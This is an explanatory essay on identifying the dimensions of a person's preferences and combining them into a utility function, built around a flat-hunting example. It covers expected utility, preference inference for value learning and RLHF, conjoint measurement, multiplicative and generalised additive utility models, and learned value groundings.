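# Finding the dimensions of a person's preferences and combining them into one utility function

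## The problem and the concepts it needs

The options people choose between usually differ in several respects at once. Decision analysts, economists and machine-learning researchers study how to find out which respects a person cares about and how much each one matters, and how to combine them into a single ranking. They mostly represent the ranking as a utility function, which assigns higher numbers to preferred outcomes. Software that acts on a person's behalf needs something like this because it will have to choose between options the person has never compared.

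Mira is looking for a flat and has two offers. Flat 1 costs 900 euros a month, has a 50-minute commute and scores 8 out of 10 for quiet. Flat 2 costs 1,200 euros, has a 20-minute commute and scores 4 for quiet. An adviser who wants to choose for her has four separate tasks.

- **Finding the dimensions.** A dimension is one respect in which the options differ and about which she may care. Rent, commute and quiet are the ones she mentioned. The flats also differ in light, heating and landlord, and she may care about one of these without having said so.
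- **Measuring each one.** Flat 2 saves her 30 minutes each way. If she travels to work twenty days a month, that is 20 hours, and the extra 300 euros of rent prices each hour at 15 euros before she has given up any quiet. Whether she would pay that depends on her exchange rate between money and time, which no advertisement contains.
- **Combining them.** The adviser might give each flat a score for rent, one for commute and one for quiet, and add them up. That is an additive model, and it assumes that the worth of quiet does not depend on the commute. If a long commute goes with working from home most days, the assumption looks doubtful.
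- **Extending the result.** Next week someone offers her a houseboat. Her answers about two flats now have to yield a verdict on something she did not have in mind when she gave them.

Mistakes in one task cause mistakes in the others. If quiet flats in Mira's city tend to be dark, and she dislikes dark rooms, an adviser who leaves out light will underestimate how much she cares about quiet.

### Preference, order and quantity

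The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation of the form "an agent prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, unlike the claim that X is better than Y, and comparative because it relates two items, unlike the claim that X is good.

Most theories add two conditions, completeness and transitivity. Completeness means that, for any two options, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if she finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then she finds X at least as good as Z. Real people violate both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer decides each pairwise comparison by a different colour, and ends up preferring box 1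 to box 2, box 2 to box 3 and box 3 to box 1. Mira's preferences between flats could form the same kind of cycle if she compared them on rent, commute and quiet. No set of numbers could then represent her preferences, because the number for the first flat would have to be higher than itself.

The best-known argument that circular preferences are irrational is the money pump. A stamp collector with such preferences pays 10 cents each time she swaps her stamp for one she prefers, and after three swaps she has her original stamp back and has lost 30 cents. The argument assumes that she will keep paying for swaps however many she has already made.

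If Mira's preferences over a list of flats are complete and transitive, numbers can represent them. An ordinal utility function represents only the order of her preferences. If she prefers flat A to flat B, and either flat to the room she rents now, the utilities 100, 2 and 1 represent her preferences as well as 3, 2 and 1 do. In a cardinal utility function, the relative sizes of the gaps between the numbers also have meaning. Adding up utilities for rent, commute and quiet requires this, because the order within each dimension doesn't determine whether a gain in one makes up for a loss in another.

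Economists once assumed that utility was cardinal and thought of it as an amount of pleasure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and told his colleagues to use only the order of a person's preferences. But as *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, without a numerical quantity there is no probability-weighted average for a rational agent to maximise. Frank Ramsey saw in 1926 that choices under uncertainty carry more information than an ordering. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

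Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences over lotteries and deduced the utilities of the outcomes from them, according to HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern*. They require preferences to satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity means that if Mira ranks X above Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y. Independence means that if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble between X and some third outcome to the same gamble with Y in place of X. If her preferences meet these conditions, there is a function u such that she ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of p(x)·u(x) over the outcomes x, where p(x) is the probability of x.

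To apply the procedure to Mira, we offer her a choice between flat 2 for certain and a draw that gives her flat 1 with probability p and otherwise leaves her in her present room. Suppose she is indifferent between the two when p = 0.6. If we set u(flat 1) = 1 and u(room) = 0, then u(flat 2) must be 0.6.

The 1 and the 0 were arbitrary, though. If u represents her preferences over lotteries, so does v = a·u + b for any positive a and any b, and no other kind of function does. With a = 10 and b = 20, her utilities become 30, 26 and 20, and she is still indifferent at a probability of 0.6, because 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 20 = 26. Her preferences therefore determine her utility function except for its zero point and unit, which also differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Squaring the original numbers gives 1, 0.36 and 0, which keeps the order of the outcomes but wrongly implies that she is indifferent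 at 0.36.

Economists disagree about how much more to read into the 0.6. *Expected utility* (2002) cites Leonard Savage's warning against confusing this function with the older notion of utility in riskless situations, and Kenneth Arrow's description of cardinal utility under certainty as "a meaningless concept". Mira's 0.6 may reflect a dislike of gambling as much as her liking for flat 2, so an adviser who uses it to say how strongly she prefers one flat to another when no gamble is involved is making an extra assumption.

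### Choices that vary

People also choose differently on different days. The Bradley–Terry model allows for this by making the probability of a choice depend on the difference in utility:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

If u(flat 1) = 1.0 and u(flat 2) = 0.2, the difference is 0.8. Since exp(−0.8) is about 0.45, Mira picks flat 1 with probability 1/(1 + 0.45), or about 69 per cent. If the utilities were equal, the probability would be 50 per cent.

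Adding a constant to both utilities leaves the probability unchanged, so the zero point stays arbitrary. The unit is not arbitrary, because doubling both utilities raises the difference to 1.6 and the probability to about 83 per cent. The model therefore represents a strong preference and consistent choice in the same way, as a large difference in utility. If Mira picks flat 1 on 69 occasions out of 100, the formula cannot be used to tell whether she has a mild preference that she follows carefully or a strong one that she follows carelessly.

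### Why value learning meets this problem

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people want, instead of having programmers write it down. Developers use a version of it in training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a network that predicts how much people will prefer an output. They then train the language model further to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

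Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates the difficulty with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two different models. There is no correct choice between them. A rater may pick one for its rhyme or its imagery, but the click does not record which. At best, Lambert writes, such modelling compresses a multidimensional reward into a single number. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem justifies this in theory, but on assumptions that raters do not clearly meet, because their preferences drift and the way a screen displays the options influences their choices.

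*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the general outlook "preferentist" and criticises it. One thesis it lists is the descriptive claim that people approximately maximise the satisfaction of their preferences and that a utility or reward function can represent those preferences. The word "approximately" matters because people's choices can also reflect their irrationalities. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities*, warn that a system trained on human behaviour may classify these irrationalities as values and then optimise for them. If Mira habitually underrates how much a long commute will wear her down, a system that assumes her choices reflect her preferences will conclude that she hardly minds commuting and keep finding her distant flats.

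### Why behaviour does not fix preferences

We can't fix this problem by inferring Mira's preferences and her mistakes together from her behaviour alone, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed.

They describe a person with two unknowns. One is a reward function R, which scores actions in situations and represents her preferences. The other is a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation. The planner contains all her rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy π when p(R) = π. They also assume the observer knows the policy perfectly, so watching her for longer cannot help.

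Suppose Mira signs for flat 1. At least three accounts of her fit.

| Account | Score of flat 1 | Score of flat 2 | How she chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, and wants flat 1 | 1 | 0 | takes the highest score | flat 1 |
| Irrational, and wants flat 2 | −1 | 0 | takes the lowest score | flat 1 |
| Wants nothing in particular | 0 | 0 | takes flat 1 whatever the scores | flat 1 |

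The same trick works for every situation at once. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function it is given and always outputs the observed policy. So behaviour cannot rule out any reward function. Drawing on an earlier theorem, they also note that whatever an assistant does in this ignorance, some reward function exists under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

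A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the irrational Mira in the table, though most people will find her contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. A short instruction, applying the planner to the reward, turns any compatible pair into the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. A few equally short instructions build the silly pairs from the policy, for instance by scoring 1 for whatever she does and 0 for everything else, so these pairs are close to the minimum complexity. For the perverse Mira, define −p as the planner that does with any reward R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length, so every account of a person has a counterpart with the opposite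 goal that is about as simple.

The paper also argues for the conjecture that the sensible account is more complex than the silly ones. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods, and a sensible account would have to state how strong that effect is, for which goods and for which person. Judgements of what counts as rational also vary between cultures, and people's judgements of their own values shift with the order of the questions. I find these arguments persuasive but not conclusive, and the paper itself describes them as mostly qualitative. The mirror-image result does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the sensible account were the simplest, its opposite would be almost as simple.

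There are technical ways around this problem, but none is attractive. Program length depends on the programming language, so one could design a language in which the sensible account has the shortest code, but then choosing the language amounts to choosing the answer. The "wants nothing" account still scores low on complexity when running time is counted as well as length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex excludes the standard silly pairs, but it doesn't exclude a combination that uses one silly pair in some situations and another in the rest.

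An assumption about the planner does get around the theorem. Much work in the field assumes noisy rationality, which means that a person picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. An adviser who fits that formula to Mira's choices gets definite answers because the adviser has already assumed that her mistakes are random noise, but her blind spot about commuting is not random.

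A more practical objection is that in real life we do work out what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which only four tens would beat, and Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls, which could serve either of two goals that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want money and think, based on the cards, that she will win. Or she may want Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that he has the tens.

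In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong concedes that Alice's friends would soon know whether she wants love or money from how she responds to Bob's flirtations or what she does after glimpsing his cards. He argues that they can tell because they share many assumptions about how humans work. Without those assumptions, an agent could want love and yet act in every situation like someone who wants money. He calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He and Mindermann call the missing ingredient normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone cannot supply them.

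### Armstrong's response: partial preferences

The theorem treats a person as a policy, and two different mechanisms can have the same policy. In *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I*, Armstrong responds by looking at the mechanism. If Alice were a program, we could check whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when the chance is high, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when the chance is low. This works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest, and a brain has no named variables.

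Armstrong made this the basis of a research agenda in June 2019. In the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), an interview about the agenda, he places human preferences in people's internal models of the world, where they label some outcomes as good and others as bad. People's actions and statements can both misrepresent their preferences. When someone knowingly lies about what she wants, he argues, her words diverge from what she is modelling internally, and he infers her preferences from the model.

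The agenda's basic unit is the partial preference, a preference within a person's mental model that compares situations along one axis and holds the rest fixed. The interview gives the example of someone going to the cinema who would prefer to bring a friend. The model contains the film, the person, and whether the friend is there. Because it contains so little, almost everything else in the universe could change without affecting it, and it gives no general rule about what the person wants.

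An early post, *Partial preferences and models*, makes this precise. It splits the description of a world into foreground variables y, which the person is thinking about, and background variables z, which she assumes lie in a normal range Z. She has a partial preference for y⁺ over y⁻ if, for every z in Z, the world made of y⁺ and z is better than the world made of y⁻ and z. For example, someone deciding whether to walk or run home can ignore Sweden's GDP as long as it has not suddenly dropped to zero. Armstrong later marked this version as obsolete and replaced it with a preorder, a ranking that may leave some pairs uncompared, though he granted that the preorder is a less intuitive picture of how people think.

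Mira's wish for a quiet flat fits the early version well. Quiet and noise are in the foreground, and a normal rent, a normal commute and a habitable building are in the background. Her partial preference doesn't apply to a flat that is quiet because the city has condemned the block.

Counting these mental labels as her preferences is itself a normative assumption, as Armstrong says. In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, a critic argued that the labels are no easier to identify than the preferences were, because someone still has to decide which brain states are the person's own models, and a brain that is modelling another person presumably contains the other person's labels too. Armstrong agreed that extracting the labels is no easier but denied that the problem is insoluble. He admitted that reading the models by neuroscience is for now at the "science fiction superpowers"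 end of the spectrum. The critic seems right that identifying labels instead of preferences leaves a difficult problem. The change is still useful, because evidence about mechanisms can in principle distinguish between accounts that no amount of behavioural evidence can.

The same models can also be inferred indirectly. *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* lists regret and surprise, which show that an outcome differed from what the model predicted, and statements made when a person has little reason to lie. What a relaxed, sober person confides to an impersonal computer is more reliable than what a precariously employed worker says on stage in front of the whole office. Mira's irritation in her third week of commuting would be indirect evidence of this kind.

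Armstrong's agenda is a plan to build one utility function for one person, as she is at roughly one time. He divides the work into identifying her internal models, which give her partial preferences, and combining those preferences. He would use short hypothetical questions to bring out preferences she has not yet formed. By default, a weighted sum combines most of the partial preferences, but her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences, can override the defaults. He told the Future of Life Institute that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the last is really hard to deal with, because people have no preferences about situations they have never considered. He wants the result to be a utility function for the sake of stability, arguing that an agent without one loses value through its own inconsistencies and will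 come under pressure to change.

The agenda does not cover merging different people's utilities. In *combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong leaves this as a separate, later task. He sees problems with the obvious method, which is to weight each person's utility by its intensity and add them up, because many people's preferences are about how other people behave. The von Neumann–Morgenstern result raises another problem for this method, because each person's scale has its own arbitrary unit, so Mira's 0.6 and her neighbour's 0.3 can't meaningfully be added.

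## When preferences can be split into dimensions

An adviser can score Mira's rent, commute and quiet separately and add the scores only if her preferences have a certain structure. Decision analysts know how to test for this structure, and they have other models for preferences that lack it.

### Preferential independence

The basic condition is preferential independence, which Brafman and Domshlak's *Preference Handling* defines for a set of dimensions Y and the remaining dimensions Z. Y is preferentially independent of Z if, when all the options have the same levels of Z, the person ranks the levels of Y the same way whatever those levels of Z are. In symbols, if y₁z ≿ y₂z for some z, then y₁z′ ≿ y₂z′ for every z′, where ≿ means "is at least as good as".

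To test this, the adviser asks Mira to choose between two flats that both cost 900 euros and score 8 for quiet, and differ only in their commutes of 20 and 50 minutes. The adviser then changes both rents to 1,200 euros and both quiet scores to 4, and asks again. If changing the shared rent and quiet score ever reverses her choice, commute is not preferentially independent of rent and quiet.

The condition can hold in only one direction. Brafman and Domshlak describe a buyer who, within any brand, prefers cheaper cars to more expensive ones, but prefers Toyotas among cheap cars and BMWs among expensive ones. This buyer's preference for lower prices doesn't depend on the brand, but which brand they prefer depends on the price.

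An additive model requires every group of dimensions to be independent of the rest, and testing dimensions one at a time can miss a group that isn't. Suppose Mira is choosing between flats, some of which have a study. She would travel to work on 20 days a month without a study and only 4 with one. A shorter commute saves her an hour each day she travels, and she values an hour at 15 euros, so she would pay up to 300 euros more a month for it without a study but only 60 with one. With the other dimensions held fixed, she always prefers the shorter commute, the lower rent and the flat with a study, so each dimension passes the test by itself. But if the shorter commute costs 200 euros more a month, she takes it when neither flat has a study and refuses it when both do, so her preferences over rent and commute together depend on the study.

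An additive model can't represent this, because it gives the shorter commute the same value in every flat. In an example from *Representing, Eliciting, and Reasoning with Preferences* (Brafman and Domshlak, 2009), if a sunroof is worth $1,000 on a new Porsche, an additive model makes it worth $1,000 on any other car.

### The additive representation theorem

With only two dimensions, independence does not guarantee an additive model. Bouyssou and Pirlot show this in *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM* with a ranking of nine options. Here is their ranking applied to flats, with 1 as the best.

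| | Quiet 9 | Quiet 6 | Quiet 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 35 minutes | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 50 minutes | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Someone with this ranking always prefers a shorter commute and always prefers more quiet, so both dimensions are independent. But no commute scores c and quiet scores q can be added to reproduce the ranking. The 20-minute flat with quiet 3 beats the 35-minute flat with quiet 6, which beats the 50-minute flat with quiet 9, so c(20) + q(3) must be larger than c(50) + q(9). However, the 50-minute flat with quiet 6 beats the 35-minute flat with quiet 3, and the 35-minute flat with quiet 9 beats the 20-minute flat with quiet 6. If we add these two inequalities and cancel the terms that appear on both sides, c(50) + q(9) must be larger than c(20) + q(3), which is a contradiction.

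In 1960, the economist Gérard Debreu found conditions that guarantee an additive model. The psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey independently found such conditions in 1964. The field is called conjoint measurement, and David Krantz and colleagues wrote its standard treatment in 1971. Bouyssou and Pirlot's version for three or more dimensions that matter to the person requires her preferences to meet four conditions.

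- They are complete and transitive.
- Every group of dimensions is preferentially independent of the rest.
- If one level of quiet would make a flat better than some target and another would make it worse, a level in between makes it exactly as good. This is restricted solvability.
- Equal steps of improvement on a dimension, however small, eventually add up to more than any given improvement on it. This is the Archimedean condition, and people who would give up any amount of one thing for the least bit of another violate it.

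The proof constructs the scales by marking off steps of equal value in each dimension. The starting point is a flat with a 50-minute commute and quiet 4, where both scales are set to zero, and the step from 50 to 40 minutes counts as one unit. The adviser asks what quiet score would make a 50-minute flat exactly as good as a 40-minute flat with quiet 4. Mira says 5, so the step from quiet 4 to 5 is also worth one unit. The adviser then asks what quiet score would make a 50-minute flat as good as a 40-minute flat with quiet 5, and she says 7. The step from 5 to 7 is therefore worth one unit too, which gives q(4) = 0, q(5) = 1 and q(7) = 2. The adviser can now use the step from quiet 4 to 5 to mark off equal steps in commute. If a 33-minute flat with quiet 4 is as good to her as a 40-minute flat with quiet 5, then c(50) = 0, c(40) = 1 and c(33) = 2.

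A 33-minute flat with quiet 5 and a 40-minute flat with quiet 7 now both score 3. If commute and quiet are the only dimensions, the four conditions so far don't guarantee that Mira is indifferent between these flats. The theorem for two dimensions therefore adds a fifth, the Thomsen condition, which requires her to be indifferent. With three or more dimensions, the Thomsen condition is unnecessary because independence also covers groups of dimensions, which makes it a much stronger assumption.

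Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, describes a house buyer whose preferences violate a closely related condition. Extra space is valuable in a cheap house, because the buyer has money left for parties, but in an expensive house there is no money for parties and extra space only means more cleaning. A fixed number of points for space would therefore be wrong for one of the two houses.

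If the conditions hold, each dimension can be given a function so that Mira prefers whichever flat has the larger sum of their values. These functions are unique, except that one can multiply them all by the same positive number and add a separate constant to each. The adviser can therefore compare a gap in quiet with a gap in commute without asking about gambles. This comparison depends on choosing to represent her ranking by a sum. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that exponentiating the sum turns it into a product, which ranks the options the same way.

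Solvability is a problem for dimensions with only a few levels, such as the number of balconies, because an exact match may not exist. For a finite list of options, Bouyssou and Pirlot recommend using linear programming to check directly whether suitable scores exist. The adviser writes each of Mira's comparisons as an inequality between unknown scores, and a solver checks whether any set of scores satisfies every inequality. If one does, it is usually not unique. In one of Bouyssou and Pirlot's examples, with six options, the score of one level can be either 1 or 2 while the other scores stay the same.

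### Gambles and the multiplicative form

The theorem covers choices between flats whose features Mira knows. If she also has to choose between gambles, an additive utility function requires a stricter condition called additive independence. Her ranking of gambles must depend only on the probability of each level on each dimension, not on which levels occur together.

The adviser can test this with two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Mira a quiet flat close to work, and tails gives her a noisy one far away. In the second, heads gives her a noisy flat close to work, and tails gives her a quiet one far away. Both tosses give her a 50 per cent chance of quiet and a 50 per cent chance of a short commute, so additive independence requires her to be indifferent between them, though many people would not be.

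A weaker condition, utility independence, still leads to a simple formula. Ralph Keeney introduced it in *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences*. Suppose the commute is 20 minutes and the adviser asks Mira which guaranteed quiet score would be as good as a coin toss between 2 and 8. She says 4. Quiet is utility independent of commute if her answers to all such questions stay the same when the commute is 50 minutes.

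If every group of dimensions is utility independent of the rest, her utility function is either additive or multiplicative. Keeney and Howard Raiffa made the multiplicative form well known in their textbook of 1976:

1 + kU = ∏(1 + k·kᵢ·uᵢ)

U is the utility of the whole flat and runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Each uᵢ is the utility of one dimension, also from 0 to 1. Each kᵢ is the overall utility of a flat that is best on dimension i and worst on all the others. The kᵢ determine the constant k, because the flat that is best on everything must have U = 1.

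Let u₁ stand for quiet and u₂ for commute, with k₁ = k₂ = 0.4. Setting all the utilities to 1 gives 1 + k = (1 + 0.4k)², or 0.2k = 0.16k², so k = 1.25. Multiplying out the formula then gives

U = 0.4u₁ + 0.4u₂ + 0.2u₁u₂

Quiet and a short commute are each worth 0.4 to Mira on their own, but together they are worth 1. She gains the extra 0.2 from having both, perhaps because she gets home early enough to enjoy a quiet evening. The first coin toss above has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second only 0.4, so she prefers to risk getting neither for the chance of getting both.

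The sign of the interaction depends on whether the kᵢ add up to more or less than 1. If both were 0.7, k would be about −0.82 and U would be 0.7u₁ + 0.7u₂ − 0.4u₁u₂. Either feature would then give her most of what she wants, so she would prefer the second coin toss. If the kᵢ add up to exactly 1, k is zero and the model is additive.

Some values require a pure product of their dimensions. Morton's example is the quality-adjusted life year, which health economists calculate by multiplying the length of a life by a factor for its quality. Zero extra years of life have no value, however healthy they would be, but a weighted sum of length and quality would give them some.

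Checking every group of dimensions would be laborious, but Keeney showed in *Multiplicative Utility Functions* that it is enough to make as many assumptions as there are dimensions, each about trade-offs between two dimensions or gambles over one. *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* (Fishburn and Keeney, 1975) also derived the quasi-additive form, which allows a separate coefficient for each product of utilities. *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) reported that analysts used such models for decisions like where to put an airport.

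However, the multiplicative form is less of a departure from the additive one than it looks. Taking logarithms in the example gives

ln(1 + 1.25U) = ln(1 + 0.5u₁) + ln(1 + 0.5u₂)

The left side rises whenever U does, so the sum on the right ranks flats exactly as U does. An adviser who only sees Mira choose between flats with known features therefore can't tell whether U includes the 0.2. The adviser can tell from those choices whether having a study changes her exchange rate between rent and commute. If it does, no sum of single-dimension terms can represent her preferences, so the multiplicative form can't either.

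### Letting small groups of dimensions interact

Generalised additive models, which Peter Fishburn developed in the late 1960s, can represent Mira's preferences about the study. Instead of one term for each dimension, they have one term for each of several groups of dimensions, and a dimension can belong to more than one group. Mira's might be

V = V₁(rent) + V₂(commute, study) + V₃(quiet, study)

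Quiet is grouped with the study because noise bothers her more when she works at home. Once we know whether there is a study, commute and quiet contribute separately, so the model needs no table for all three. Brafman and Domshlak give a similar example about holidays, where the season affects both the location and the facilities a person wants, but location and facilities don't affect each other.

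A model with every dimension in one group can represent any utility function, while a model with each dimension in its own group is additive. The adviser needs far more information for the first model than for the second, as the figures for ten dimensions with five levels each show.

| Model | Calculation | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| Full table | 5¹⁰ | 9,765,625 |
| All 45 possible pairs | 45 × 5² | 1,125 |
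| Five separate pairs | 5 × 5² | 125 |
| Additive | 10 × 5 | 50 |

If Mira spent ten seconds on each flat, she would need about three years without a break to fill in the full table. A model with five pairs needs only 75 more numbers than the additive model, which is worthwhile if the pairs are the right ones.

Overlapping groups also make it harder to find the best option. An additive model lets one pick the best level on each dimension separately, but in a generalised additive model the best commute may depend on whether the home has a study, and the best choice about the study may depend on how quiet the home is. Brafman and Domshlak describe algorithms that use a graph of the overlaps to search efficiently.

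### Learning the groups from data

We still need to determine which dimensions belong together. Many earlier methods assumed the analyst already knew the groups, and others could find only small groups, usually pairs. *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2024) presents a method that learns groups of any size from examples, together with the utility function for each group.

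They first had to deal with the fact that one utility function can have many decompositions. Their example is

u = (x₁ − x₂)² + 2x₁(x₂ + x₃) + x₄

Multiplying out the formula gives x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₃ + x₄, so only x₁ and x₃ interact, although the original form looks as if x₂ does too. Even a plain sum can be split into terms in more than one way, because adding 5 to one term and subtracting 5 from another leaves the total unchanged.

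Herin and colleagues remove the ambiguity with the ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition. It requires every term except the constant to average zero along each of its dimensions, and each function has only one decomposition that satisfies this. Mira's valuation of commute and study, in euros a month compared with the worst combination, shows how it works.

| | 50-minute commute | 20-minute commute |
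|---|---|---|
| No study | 0 | 300 |
| Study | 400 | 460 |

The average of the four numbers is 290, which becomes the constant. Flats with a study average 430, so the study term is +140 with a study and −140 without. Flats with the short commute average 380, so the commute term is +90 with the short commute and −90 without. These terms predict 290 + 140 + 90 = 520 for the flat with both advantages, but Mira values it at 460, so its interaction term is −60. The interaction term is also −60 for the flat with neither advantage and +60 for the other two. If her preferences were additive, all four interaction terms would be zero.

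The learning method works as follows.

1. It starts from a set of options with a numerical rating for each, such as 70 flats that Mira has scored.
2. For every possible group of dimensions, it uses a kernel, a formula for how similar two options are on that group alone. The utility term for the group is a weighted sum of an option's similarities to the rated ones.
3. It adjusts the kernels so that every term built from them averages zero along each of its dimensions. The result is then automatically an ANOVA decomposition.
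4. It fits all the terms together by support vector regression, which ignores errors below a small tolerance and favours smooth functions. Each group has a weight, and the method adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights. Groups that do too little to improve the fit end up with a weight of zero, which makes the decomposition sparse.
5. The analyst can then merge smaller groups into larger ones that contain them, for example the term for commute into the term for commute and study.

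Herin and colleagues first tested the method on artificial utility functions, so that they could compare its results with the true functions. One function had six dimensions and an interaction among all six. After training on 70 noisy ratings, the method had a mean absolute error of 0.0065, compared with 0.0381 for the additive model and between 0.0456 and 0.0560 for models with all groups of up to two, three or four dimensions. This test favours the new method, though, because none of the other models could represent an interaction among six dimensions.

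A harder test used ten dimensions, 140 ratings and randomly generated functions. When the true functions were additive, the method found no false groups and its error was 0.026. When they contained groups of up to four or five dimensions, the error rose to just over 0.08, and between 16 and 20 per cent of the groups the method selected were not part of any true group. An adviser should therefore treat a learned group as a hypothesis about Mira and ask her about it.

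Herin and colleagues also used six real datasets, training on 80 per cent of the examples and measuring the error on the rest.

| Dataset | Additive | Groups of up to two | Sparse method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessments of job candidates | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Ratings of lecturers | 0.232 | 0.171 | 0.124 |
| Accepting or rejecting candidates | 0.201 | 0.118 | 0.047 |
| Processor performance | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
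| Fuel consumption of cars | 0.056 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Quality of cities | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.051 |

The method made a large difference on two datasets and almost none on the other four. Simple linear regression had the lowest error, 0.082, on the assessments of job candidates. Processor performance and fuel consumption are not anyone's preferences, so those results show only that the method can fit such functions. The lecturer ratings are anonymous and may combine the preferences of several people. The evidence that one person's values contain large interacting groups is therefore weak. Additive models did well on several datasets, which suggests starting with an additive model.

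None of the real datasets has more than seven dimensions. The number of possible groups is 1,023 for ten dimensions and over a million for twenty, so Herin and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the groups or using a faster optimisation procedure. Their method also needs numerical ratings. They say it would be easy to adapt to comparisons between pairs of options, but they did not test this.

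### Independence depends on the description

Whether Mira's preferences are additive depends on which dimensions the adviser uses to describe the flats. Commute and study interact because both affect how long she spends travelling. If the adviser replaces them with hours of travel per month, the four flats in the table above require about 33, 13, 7 and 3 hours. At 15 euros an hour, this dimension reproduces all four of her valuations, and the interaction between commute and study disappears. The study may still interact with quiet.

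Describing the same options differently can also destroy independence. Suppose Mira values each square metre at 20 euros a month, so that her utility is 20 × size − rent, which is additive in size and rent. If a website lists size and price per square metre instead, her utility in those terms is size × (20 − price per square metre). At 15 euros per square metre she prefers 60 square metres to 40, and at 25 euros she prefers 40 to 60. Her preference for size now seems to depend on the price per square metre, although she still values each square metre at 20 euros.

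Bouyssou and Pirlot report that many authors blame failures of independence almost entirely on badly chosen dimensions. Most gourmets want red wine with beef and white wine with fish, so main course and wine are not independent. Someone who likes variety may prefer pizza today if there will be steak tomorrow, and steak today if there will be pizza tomorrow. Making variety its own dimension fixes this. For someone who doesn't like black coffee and so can't value coffee and milk separately, Morton suggests treating coffee with milk as a single option.

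These remedies are often sensible, but the claim that better dimensions would restore independence can always be defended, because merging everything into a single dimension called "how good the flat is" makes any preference additive. The adviser learns nothing from such a dimension. A new dimension is useful only if Mira can judge it more easily than the flat as a whole. Hours of travel meets this condition because she can work it out from the address and the number of days she goes to the office.

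## Naming dimensions from theory, interviews and language models

Hours of travel worked well as a dimension because Mira can judge it, but the adviser had to think of it first. The adviser could take a list of dimensions from a psychological theory, ask Mira what matters to her, or use a language model to generate possible reasons for preferring one flat to another. All three methods produce named dimensions, which Mira can read and object to. But she may not care about a named dimension, and the number assigned to it may not measure what the name suggests.

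### Values from a theory

Researchers in value learning often cite a list of ten basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz tested in 20 countries and published in 1992. The values are self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Schwartz arranges them in a circle. People who value power highly tend to value its neighbour, achievement, too and to care less about universalism, which is on the opposite side. In his survey, people rate how important each value is as a guiding principle in their lives. Some people rate everything as important, so Schwartz corrects for each person's average rating.

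The survey would give the adviser ten numbers for Mira, but none of them is about flats. Even if security scores highest, the adviser still has to decide whether a ground-floor flat threatens it, and whether a high rent threatens it more. The survey lacks what researchers call the grounding of a value, which is a function that scores how far each option promotes that value.

In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn both the grounding and the weights from data. They assume that the list of values already exists and that people in the field roughly agree on what each one means. They want their definition of a value to fit theories like Schwartz's, but their experiments use other values.

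Experts provide the data for learning the grounding. They compare courses of action on one value at a time and rate how much better one is than the other, from 0 to 1. The strength of each preference matters because the rewards for the different values are later added up. The Bradley–Terry formula turns each strength into a difference in reward. If the strengths are exact and a chain of comparisons connects all the courses of action, the learned reward differs from the true one only by a constant.

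The procedure then fits the weights by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent wants from how it behaves. It starts with initial weights, computes how an agent with those weights would act, and adjusts the weights until the predicted actions are as frequent as the observed ones.

The researchers tested this on simulated agents, whose true weights they knew. In one simulation, firefighters in a burning high-rise weigh professionalism (following good practice) against proximity (saving lives at all costs). The learned rewards ranked over 98 per cent of new pairs of action sequences correctly, whichever weights the researchers used to combine them. The procedure also recovered the agents' weights almost exactly, finding 0.201 and 0.800 for an agent with weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

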